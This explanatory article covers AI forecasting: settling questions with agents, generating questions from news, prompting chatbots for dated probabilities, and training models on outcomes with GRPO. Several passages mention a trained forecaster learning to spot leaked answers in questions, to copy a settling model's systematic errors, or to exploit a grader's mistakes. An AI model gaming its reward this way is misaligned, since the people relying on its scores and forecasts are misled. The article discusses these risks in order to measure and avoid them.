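To measure the agents' error rate, an expert forecaster carefully settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The agents made four errors. They wrongly settled one question as yes and one as no, and they answered two that they should have annulled. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so settling the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

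| | Found among 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulment | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1–8.4% |
| Questions the agents settled wrongly | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6–9.8% |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts because Bosse and colleagues started by assuming that every possible rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary questions to the sample, one with the fault and one without, so three in 100 becomes four in 102.

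Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% favourably with Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. But 8% lies within their interval, so the true rates could be about the same. FutureSearch's questions also covered less than three months, and a question that stays open for years has more time to run into a problem that gets it annulled. The result is still impressive for an automated system, since people write Metaculus's questions.

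The agents were much worse at recognising when to annul. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, the agents should have annulled about 58, but they annulled only five, all through the Claude tiebreaker. The Gemini agents tended to accept a snippet from a search page without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

Establishing that something did not happen is also hard. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of news reports is good evidence that there wasn't one. It is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury didn't add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong. The answer was in a database, and most agents have trouble with search forms, pages that load more content on a click, and long PDFs.

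Three agents running on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If they all overlook the same database entry, they agree, and the tiebreaker never runs. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 or more, so changing the instructions added some variety. Using three different models would probably add more.

### Writing questions backwards from the news

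FutureSearch had to wait more than three months for its answers. Chandak and colleagues avoided the wait by writing questions from news already published. For their dataset OpenForesight, released in December 2025, one model read each article and wrote three questions in the future tense, each with a short answer taken from the article. A second model filtered and edited the questions. The question about Ukraine's next prime minister, for example, came from an article reporting that parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko.

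| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| News articles | 248,321 |
| Candidate questions | 744,963 |
| Questions that the article clearly answers | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing unsuitable answer types, mainly numbers | 62,279 |
| Questions settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Creating the training questions was cheap, at about $2,200, or roughly four cents for each one kept. To check the questions' quality, the researchers gave them to another model with their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly.

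The main problem is that the model writing the question has just read the answer. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, although the instructions explicitly prohibited this. The second model rewrote the passages that gave it away, which fixed about 90% of these cases, and a program discarded questions that still contained the exact answer.

A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, including ones with these leaks, became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved forecasting, and training on only 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters produced a better forecaster still.

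Searching for the exact answer can't catch every hint. In one printed example, the model must name the African country that will host the G20 summit in November 2025. The background mentions that South Africa holds the G20 presidency, and the answer is South Africa. In another, the model must name the country that will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana Transfer Scheme, and the answer is Botswana.

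A question can also reveal that something happened without revealing the answer. One of Chandak and colleagues' validation questions is which country will face a new 25% US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025 (the answer was India). The wording reveals that a 25% tariff would be announced by that date, which leaves only the country to predict.

Some questions in the future tense test knowledge rather than forecasting. Another validation question is which agency Northern Ireland's drivers will apply to for a replacement licence by 31 July 2025, but the agency that issues licences there is already public record.

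Late reporting causes a similar problem. If a newspaper reports an event two weeks after it happened and the question is given the article's date, other articles may already have revealed the answer by then. Chandak and colleagues asked the model that wrote the questions for the date of the event, and used that date or the article's, whichever was earlier. For their test questions, they also had a model search for the earliest date on which the answer was known, then reviewed the questions by hand. They considered such steps too expensive for the training set.

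### Grading answers in words

About 65% of OpenForesight's answers are names of people or places, so a grader has to decide whether the model's answer and the recorded answer refer to the same thing. Requiring identical text would reject some correct answers. On one question the recorded answer was "2027 World Cup", and the model answered "2027 Women's World Cup", which is right because the question was about a women's team. But a grader that accepted any similar text could treat the DVA, Northern Ireland's licensing agency, as the same as the DVLA, the agency for the rest of the United Kingdom.

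Chandak and colleagues leave this decision to a language model, a method known as answer matching. A small model graded answers during training, when there were many of them, and a larger one graded the final tests. On 207 questions, the two graders agreed about 97% of the time, and the researchers agreed with their decisions in at least 95% of cases. These checks included answers from the forecasting model after training, so they would probably have shown if it had learned to exploit the small grader's mistakes on a large scale.

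Answer matching can't correct a wrong recorded answer, and it works best for short answers. The researchers removed numerical answers from OpenForesight, so training on it doesn't teach a model to forecast quantities such as inflation or vote shares.

### How the methods fail

Questions written in advance can turn out to be impossible to settle, because nobody knows what the sources will publish. Writing questions backwards, from answers already in print, mostly avoids this problem but favors events that happened. Newspapers rarely report that a minister did not resign, so a model trained only on questions written this way gets little practice with events that fail to happen. In FutureSearch's set, by contrast, about 71% of the answers were "no".

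A third method combines parts of both. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model write yes-or-no questions using only news articles published up to a past date. A separate model then settled the questions using later news. This produced 5,620 questions without any waiting. The articles didn't reveal the answers to the model writing the questions, but it could still have known some of them if its training data included later events.

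| Method | What the question is based on | Where the answer comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | Current news | Agents search after the deadline | Slow, and some sources never publish the data |
| OpenForesight | An article that reports the outcome | The same article | The question can reveal the answer, or that an event took place |
| Future-as-Label | News up to a past date | Another model reads later news | Discarding unclear cases can distort the results |

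The last weakness is that Turtel and colleagues discard any question that the second model can't settle with high confidence. This is sensible if unclear cases are equally common among "yes" and "no" answers, but an event that happened usually leaves more evidence than one that didn't. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and the model settles all 30 of those questions but only 35 of the other 70. The dataset would then contain 65 questions, 46% of them answered "yes". A model trained on it would learn to assign a probability of about 46% to events that have a 30% chance of happening. Annulling questions can distort a score in the same way if the chance of annulment depends on the outcome.

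### What wrong settlements do to a score

Suppose a settler gives the wrong yes-or-no answer to a fraction e of questions at random. An event with a true chance p is then recorded as having happened with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting this number instead of p, because the score depends on the answer the settler recorded. The table shows the best report at two error rates. The lower rate matches the two wrong yes-or-no answers in FutureSearch's sample of 100.

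| True chance | Best report with 2% wrong answers | Best report with 5% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 69.2% | 68% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 94.1% |

Random errors in settling questions hardly affect the scores of forecasts near 50%, but they lower the scores of forecasts that are justifiably confident. If every question is settled correctly, an honest forecast of 99% has an expected log score of −0.056. If 2% are settled wrongly, this falls to −0.146, and a forecast of 97% does better, at −0.133. A model trained on these settlements would learn to understate its confidence, and a comparison between models could favour the less accurate one.

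A forecasting model can learn the systematic errors of the model that settles its questions. If the settling model misses one in five obscure events that happened, obscure events with a 50% chance will be recorded as happening 40% of the time, and the forecasting model will learn to predict 40%. Turtel and colleagues argue that errors by their settling model add noise but give the forecasting model nothing to exploit, because the settling model has no access to the forecasts. This does prevent the forecasting model from improving its score through persuasion, as it could with a human rater, but it doesn't prevent it from learning systematic errors.

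The model's calibration would then look perfect in any test that settled questions the same way. A developer could discover the problem only by settling some questions independently. At the pace of FutureSearch's expert, checking 100 questions by hand takes about 22 hours.

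## Getting a dated, numerical forecast from an existing model

Most people who want a forecast can't train a model, so they have to use an existing one, with whatever habits its training gave it. Developers write rules about those habits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, comes close to prohibiting vague forecasts. It treats "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" as a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". It also says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

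These rules have gaps. The rule on cowardice covers answers made vague on purpose to placate someone, but a model may write "the bank may ease policy" simply because it learned to. Claude is also allowed to keep its opinions to itself, and the honesty rules don't require a date or a percentage. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. In an earlier version, outlined in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model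 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This value alone doesn't rule out saying that rates "may" fall, because a model that says so is being truthful about its uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

Under the 2025 Spec, a user's request outranks any guideline, so the practical way to get a forecast with a date and a number is to ask for both.

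### A procedure for asking

The following steps work with any capable chatbot:

1. Ask the model to propose an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source that will settle the question. Check that they match what you want to know, because a model that chooses its own question can choose an easy one.
2. Ask how often similar events have happened in the past. This is the base rate.
3. Ask for the main reasons to expect a yes and the main reasons to expect a no.
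4. Ask for one probability. A range such as 20–40% can't be scored until somebody picks a number from it.
5. Ask what news would change the probability, and by how much.

Suppose the model first gives the familiar answer that the central bank may ease policy in the coming months. The table shows that answer revised into a dated, numerical forecast, with invented figures.

| Part | Repaired answer |
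|---|---|
| Event, threshold, deadline and source | The central bank will announce a cut of at least 0.25 percentage points in its main policy rate between 1 January and 31 March 2027, according to the rate decisions on its website. |
| Base rate | The bank cut its rate in 8 of the past 40 quarters, or 20%. |
| Reasons for | Inflation has fallen for four months, and two of the nine committee members voted for a cut at the last meeting. |
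| Reasons against | Wages are rising quickly, and the governor has said that the bank is in no hurry. |
| Probability | 30% |
| What would change it | If the inflation figure published in February is below 2.5%, the chance rises to 50%. Otherwise it falls to 20%. |

The last row also provides a check on the 30%. The two revised forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, have to average 30%, so low inflation must have a one-in-three chance. If the model assigns low inflation a 50% chance, its original forecast should have been 35%.

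Bosse and colleagues printed the instructions that FutureSearch gives its own forecasting models, which include several more checks. The model has to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly, especially when people or organizations have to agree. It has to imagine that the forecast turned out badly and explain the most likely reason. It also has to treat its probability as a price, so a model that gives a probability of 90% should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 90 cents, a coupon worth $1 if the event happens. Finally, the instructions mention that the answer will be judged by a proper scoring rule, so the model should report its actual estimate.

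The advice about the status quo addresses a real bias. On FutureSearch's questions, each model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened.

### Turning analysis into separate claims

Chatbots often answer with a paragraph of analysis that contains several predictions. For example, one might write, "Inflation should continue to ease next year, giving the bank room to cut. House prices will probably weaken further, and the government could come under pressure to call an early election." To score these predictions, someone has to separate them and add whatever each one lacks, such as a date or a number.

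| Phrase | Scorable claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation should continue to ease | The statistics office's first figure for annual inflation in June 2027 will be lower than its first figure for December 2026. | 65% |
| Giving the bank room to cut | If so, the bank will announce a cut in its main rate between 1 August and 31 December 2027. | 60% |
| House prices will probably weaken further | The official house price index will be lower for June 2027 than for December 2026. | 70% |
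| The government could come under pressure to call an early election | A national election will take place between 1 January and 31 December 2027. | 10% |

The model should supply these probabilities afresh. Working them out from "should" and "probably" would bring back all the ambiguity of those words.

The claims lose some of the original meaning. No public record measures "pressure", so the last claim is about an election instead, although a government can face great pressure and survive. Scoring the second claim shows whether a cut followed lower inflation, but not whether lower inflation caused the cut.

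Each claim must also make sense on its own. FutureSearch has a similar rule for the smaller questions its models write, which a colleague must be able to answer without having seen the main question.

Separating the claims also shows how unlikely they are to all come true, even though the paragraph reads like a single plausible outlook. If house prices are independent of the rest, the chance that the first three predictions all come true is 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 27%.

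### Research first, forecast second

FutureSearch splits forecasting into two stages. In the first, an agent searches the web and writes a summary for a forecaster without internet access. It looks for the current value of any number in the question, how often the event has happened before, and what would have settled the question last time. It must also watch for sources that define the same number differently. The example in the instructions is Ukrainian debt, which one reputable source put at 1.84 billion hryvnias and another at 7 billion. In the second stage, a model reads the summary and gives a probability.

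This arrangement lets researchers test several models on identical information. Given the same research summaries from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155, so the models differed in judgment as well as in their ability to search. Gemini 3 Pro came out weeks after GPT-5 did the research in October, so FutureSearch told it that the date was still October.

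Searching seems to matter more than any other technique. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score 3.6 times as high (worse) without search in a live test. The review also favours agents that search repeatedly, using what they find to decide what to look for next, over a single search at the start. The choice of search engine mattered little, since no provider had a consistent advantage over three seasons.

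### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether answering smaller questions first improves forecasts. For each of 500 questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would help answer the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion, and Gemini 3 Pro received these results before making its final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

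The evidence for this gain is fairly weak. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the method with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual 95% standard. The research on subquestions also took place two days after the main research, so it could have included fresher news.

The whole improvement came from lower miscalibration, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Discrimination, the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. News about an event should have raised it, which suggests that fresh news wasn't the main cause of the improvement. Subquestions seem to have made the model's confidence more realistic without helping it much to predict which events would happen.

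If so, Platt scaling may provide the same benefit with less work. It fits a curve to a model's past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses the curve to correct new forecasts, which automates the adjustment that Brier recommended for rain forecasts. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, this improved the Brier scores of bots in Metaculus tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That gain is larger than the one from subquestions, though the questions and bots were different. Platt scaling needs no extra research, but it does need a record of past forecasts, which someone asking a chatbot a single question won't have.

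### Combining several forecasts

A model can give a different probability each time someone asks the same question. One remedy is to ask several times, in separate conversations, and take the median. Suppose five answers are 25%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 95%, and the model gave the 95% because it misread the question. The mean is about 43%, but the median is 30%.

Averaging also has a mathematical advantage under the Brier score. For any set of forecasts,

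penalty of the average forecast = average penalty − variance of the forecasts

If one model forecasts 20%, another forecasts 60% and the event doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average forecast, 40%, has a penalty of 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event did happen. Averaging forecasts therefore helps most when they disagree, but the average can still score worse than the best single forecast, which here was 20%.

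This explains why a mixture of different models can beat repeated samples from one. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes a search for the best combination of five forecasts. The best one used two from a model Mantic had trained, which the next section covers, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 worsened the combination most, because its forecasts were accurate but differed from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Mantic appears to have chosen the combination using the same questions it reported results on, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

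### Forecasting when instead of whether

A probability for one deadline implies something about the probabilities for other deadlines, but forecasters easily lose track of this. FutureSearch has its models forecast several periods to check that their forecasts are consistent. In its example, a 40% chance that a company goes bankrupt within a year suggests about a 10% chance within three months.

Dividing by four is a rough approximation. If the risk is constant, the company has to survive four quarters in a row to survive the year, so the chance of surviving one quarter is the fourth root of the chance of surviving all four. For an event with a 30% chance over a year, the chance over three months is

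1 − 0.7^(1/4) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5%, compared with 7.5% from dividing by four. For FutureSearch's company, the exact figure is 12%.

The same calculation shows how a forecast should change as time passes. If nine months go by and the event hasn't happened, the chance that it happens in the rest of the year is 8.5%. A model that still answers 30% hasn't adjusted for having only three months left.

Risk often changes over time. A company with a large debt due next month might have a 25% chance of failing within three months and 40% within a year. Central banks mostly change rates at scheduled meetings, so it's better to count meetings than months. With eight meetings a year and a 30% annual chance of a cut, the chance of a cut is 4.4% in a period with one meeting and 12.5% in a period with three.

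Mantic avoids separate forecasts for each deadline by having the model describe when the event will happen. The method works as follows:

1. The model lists scenarios that could lead to the event, and gives each a weight.
2. For each scenario, it describes how the probability is spread over time.
3. A program adds up the weighted scenarios to get a single curve, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by any given date.
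4. The program reads off the chance at the deadline in the question.

The table applies this to an interest rate cut, with invented figures.

| Scenario | Weight | Cut by 31 January | Cut by 31 March | Cut by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 20% | 30% | 80% | 98% |
| No recession | 80% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Combined | 100% | 6.8% | 20% | 43.6% |

The figure for 31 March is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, which is 0.16 + 0.04, or 20%. Most of it comes from the less likely scenario. A reader who thinks a recession is twice as likely can change the weights and get 35%. The combined chance also can't fall as the deadline moves later, as it could if each deadline were forecast separately.

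It isn't clear how much this method improves accuracy. Mantic tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with and without its full system, which includes the research and the tools for describing scenarios. The model did much better with the system. Even after training, the model without the system did worse than the untrained model with it. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of the research, and the research could account for most of the difference.

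### Advice that failed, and what bot makers reported

Metaculus runs tournaments in which automated forecasters, or bots, compete on the same questions. Bot makers try many kinds of prompts, and some sensible-sounding ones have done badly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists several:

- Prompts described as "Bayesian", meaning that the model starts from a prior probability and updates it with evidence, did significantly worse in two rounds of tests. The samples were small. The result is still awkward for the procedure above, which also starts from a base rate and adjusts it, though without formal calculations.
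- Having the model forecast as several different personalities and combining the answers brought little or no improvement in two small tests. One prize winner called it a mistake.
- Metaculus used software to search for a prompt that brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to those of the human crowd. The new prompt beat the original by that measure, but on about 350 live questions it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

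Adjusting the final numbers by a formula is also risky. Some bots "extremize" by moving every forecast away from 50%, on the theory that models' forecasts are too close to it. In spring 2026 these bots tended to score worse. A bot maker quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* tried two similar adjustments and dropped both because they seemed to hurt calibration. Platt scaling is safer because it estimates the correction from past results, so it moves forecasts towards 50% if earlier ones were overconfident.

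The same bot maker's largest miss, almost twice as large as the next, happened because the bot hadn't been told that a question about whether something will happen before a date covers only the future. Stating the first day of the period, as in the repaired answer about the central bank, prevents this mistake.

Metaculus also surveys bot makers after each season and compares their methods with their scores. Scaffolding is the code that runs searches for a model, asks it for several forecasts and combines them. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat simple bots running on the same models by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus concluded that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of progress. This probably overstates the benefit for a typical bot maker, because the comparison used only the five most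 successful bots. But simple bots have been falling in the rankings. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best single-prompt bot came 2nd in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026.

The surveys provide less evidence about which parts of the scaffolding help. Metaculus published the spring results in *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026). The table compares how bots' methods correlated with their scores in the two seasons.

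| Method | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The autumn correlations for capping and for explicit base rates disappeared in spring. The comparison is inexact because those two autumn figures cover only prize winners, while the spring figures cover 42 bots of all kinds. In spring, the correlation was +0.24 for researching subquestions and −0.19 for combining several forecasts. The largest was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast.

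Four of the 33 spring results passed the usual 5% threshold, when one or two would be expected to by chance, and none was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. The makers of only 48 of the 180 scored bots answered, and prize winners had to answer to collect their money, so unsuccessful bots are underrepresented. A method also counts as used even if the bot maker implemented it badly. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against combining forecasts, which 86% of the autumn prize winners did.

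Capping can still make sense for a bot that occasionally misreads questions. On Metaculus's scale, changing a forecast from 99% to 95% lowers the score by about 4 points if the event happens and raises it by about 161 if it doesn't. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score if more than about 2.5% of its 99% forecasts are wrong.

### Whether the number means anything

A percentage that a model produces only when asked can still be informative. A common objection is that the model makes the number up, since a chatbot that would have said "may" has no 30% stored anywhere. But many human forecasters also produce a number only when asked. Comparing many such numbers with what happened shows whether they are informative.

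The models tested on FutureSearch's questions did better than invented numbers should have, since those should do no better than a constant forecast. Someone who knew in advance that 29.2% of the events would happen, and always forecast that figure, would have had a Brier score of about 0.207 (lower is better). The weakest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.179, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. Mantic's results were similar on Metaculus's baseline score, where always saying 50% scores 0 and higher is better. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved as yes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3, while the untrained gpt-oss-120b scored 38.6 with Mantic's research and tools.

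The numbers are much less precise than they look. In FutureSearch's main test, the models' miscalibration, measured as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, ranged from 0.013 to 0.026. Taking the square root gives a typical gap of about 11 to 16 percentage points, so a forecast of 37% from one of these models shouldn't be taken as meaningfully different from 35%.

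Forecasts can also be imprecise because a model gives different answers to the same question. Mantic had gpt-oss-120b forecast each training question eight times from the same research, and found that the answers were almost never identical. Small differences are harmless, because a model that describes scenarios in detail will rarely arrive at the same figure twice, but large ones are more worrying. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a test by Berman that brought in a second model when separate forecasts of the same question were far apart. This happened in 21% of cases with a single search and in 6% with repeated searching. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from incomplete research, which is easier to fix than a model that answers at random.

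Someone using a chatbot can run a small version of this test by asking the same question five times, each in a new conversation. If the answers range from 28% to 34%, the median is at least a stable summary of the model's information. If they range from 10% to 70%, the model probably needs better information or a clearer question. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Accuracy can only be checked against a record of settled forecasts, and FutureSearch's record covers questions that closed within about three months, so it is weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast about 2040.

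## Training models on what actually happened

Developers can use a record of settled forecasts both to measure a model's accuracy and to improve it. Outcome-based training scores a model's forecasts against real events, then adjusts the model to produce more forecasts like the ones that scored well. Unlike a human rating, the score for a forecast about a March rate cut depends on whether the bank made the cut, so sounding convincing doesn't raise the score.

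### One training step

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a recipe that anyone can download and run. It trains Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on questions from betting markets. One of them is whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain in July 2025. A training step works like this:

1. The program picks a question with a known outcome that came after the model's knowledge cutoff. This takes some guesswork, because the model reportedly gives early 2025 as its cutoff but its developer hasn't confirmed the date.
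2. The program writes a prompt with the question, the conditions for settling it, and background material available the day before the match. It leaves out the result and the market's odds.
3. The model answers the same prompt 32 times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the forecasts differ.
4. The program gives each forecast a reward of 1 minus its Brier penalty. An answer that isn't a valid probability gets 0.
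5. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Each step covers 16 questions at once.

The last stage needs a standard for "better", since a reward of 0.8 could be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Most of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each forecast only with the others on the same question. A forecast's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The table shows the calculation for four invented forecasts. Real Madrid did not win, so lower forecasts get higher rewards.

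| Forecast | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.9375 | +0.11 |
| 35% | 0.8775 | +0.05 |
| 45% | 0.7975 | −0.03 |
| 55% | 0.6975 | −0.13 |

GRPO then makes the text of the 25% answer more probable and the text of the 55% answer less probable, in proportion to their advantages. It applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, including any reasoning before the number, because the reward doesn't show which words helped. If all the forecasts are identical, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

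On 256 later questions, the recipe improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171. Always predicting the share of training questions that resolved as yes would have scored 0.229. The same recipe improved GLM-5.3's score from 0.205 to 0.153. Roughly a fifth of GLM's gain probably came from better formatting, since 1.4% of its answers were invalid before training and each received a full-point penalty.

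### Why one outcome is weak evidence

The 25% forecast scored better because Real Madrid didn't win, but it wasn't necessarily the best forecast. Suppose the team's true chance of winning was 40%. The table shows the advantages under both results and their average, weighted by each result's probability.

| Forecast | Advantage without a win (60%) | Advantage with a win (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
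| 25% | +0.11 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| 35% | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| 45% | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 55% | −0.13 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

On average, training favours the two forecasts closest to 40%, as it should. But these average advantages are only 0.01 in size, while a single result can produce one of 0.19, so any one update depends mostly on luck. Sampling more forecasts of the same match wouldn't help, because they would all share the same result.

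More questions help because the model has tendencies that affect many forecasts. Suppose it assigns about 60% to a type of event that happens 70% of the time, and consider a forecast that is higher than the rest of its group by a small amount d. The forecast's advantage is 0.8d when the event happens and −1.2d when it doesn't, for an average of 0.2d. Training therefore raises the forecasts in the long run, although 30% of outcomes lower them. The typical error from luck is 0.23d with 16 questions, slightly more than the average advantage, but only 0.03d with 1,024 questions, about a seventh of the average advantage.

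These figures assume that the questions are independent, which isn't quite true of the recipe. The football match, for example, produces three questions (on a Madrid win, a Paris win and a draw), and only one can resolve as yes.

A single outcome can also reward poor reasoning. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a trained model's full reasoning on whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The forecast was dated 11 June 2026, but the model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned about what he would do if elected. It gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, so the penalty was only 0.04. During training, such a score could have reinforced the outdated reasoning along with the forecast. Training can correct the mistake only through other questions on which it leads to a larger penalty.

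Training on new questions works better than repeating old ones. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, because repetition led it to overfit severely by memorizing the outcomes. The Thinking Machines recipe goes through its 1,024 questions twice. Qwen's Brier score on the later questions was 0.174 after the first pass, worsened to 0.193 midway through the second, and ended at 0.171, so the second pass helped little.

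### How dividing by the spread breaks calibration

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates similar in size across questions. This has helped in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, but it can make forecasting models overconfident.

To see why, suppose that a group of forecasts lies close to q, that the event's true chance is p, and that one forecast in the group is q + d, where d is small. Under the Brier reward, ignoring terms in d², the forecast's advantage is

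- 2(1 − q)d if the event happens
- −2qd if it doesn't

The average push, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is

p × 2(1 − q)d − (1 − p) × 2qd = 2(p − q)d

Training moves the forecast, q, towards the true chance, p, and stops changing it when the two are equal.

Now let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. Dividing by it leaves an advantage of d/s in the first case and −d/s in the second, and the average push becomes

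p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s

The formula no longer contains the current forecast, q. If the true chance is 70%, the average push is 0.4d/s whether the group is at 60% or at 98%, so nothing stops the forecasts from rising to 100%. If the true chance is below 50%, they fall to 0%. The Brier score normally prevents this by penalizing a confident miss far more than it rewards a confident hit, but the division makes the two count equally. This produces the same push as the absolute-error score, which is improper. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the same cancellation occurs.

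In the football example, the division changes the average advantages of the four forecasts to +0.17, +0.18, +0.01 and −0.36. Training now strongly favours 25% over 45%, although 45% is closer to the true 40%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) works out the general form of this bias. The division weights each outcome according to how widely the rewards vary when that outcome occurs. The bias is small when a model's forecasts are spread across the whole range, and it grows as they cluster together.

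They tested the theory with a very simple model that learned to forecast 20 categories of event, each with its own fixed probability. Its forecasts could range from 1% to 99%. With the division, it ended up forecasting 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way because the extreme forecasts were still on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

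The same thing happened when Bereket and Leskovec trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

Forecasts of world events show the effect too. When Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled comparison, changing only the division and training with both the Brier and the log score. The division gradually worsened the forecasts under both scores but left accuracy about the same. They also extended the theory to questions with more than two answers, where the division can sharpen the probabilities, flatten them or shift them between answers. In their runs, it sharpened them.

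Several other teams have dropped the division, including Chandak and colleagues and Mantic. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues also subtracted only the group's average.

### Choosing what to reward

When a model must give both an answer and a probability, developers have to decide how much to reward each. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards while developing OpenForecaster-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Rewarding only correct answers made the model badly overconfident. Its open-answer score fell below 0, which is worse than if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.

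Rewarding only the open-answer score fixed the calibration but improved accuracy less. Under this reward, the model often answered "Unknown". When a model doesn't guess on hard questions, GRPO has no correct guesses to reinforce. Adding the extra point for a right answer produced the best accuracy without worsening the open-answer score. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used the Brier score alone.

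Damani and colleagues found similar results with questions that already had answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the open-answer score as its reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model sometimes had to guess. Ordinary training, which rewards only whether the answer is right, left a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% for ordinary training and 62.1% for RLCR.

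RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. The reward mattered much more than this instruction. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

Both the Brier score and the log score can work for yes-or-no questions. Mantic's post for Thinking Machines reports steadier training with the Brier score, possibly because a single bad forecast can't produce an enormous penalty. Turtel and colleagues trained successfully with the log score in *Future-as-Label*, but limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which also caps the penalty.

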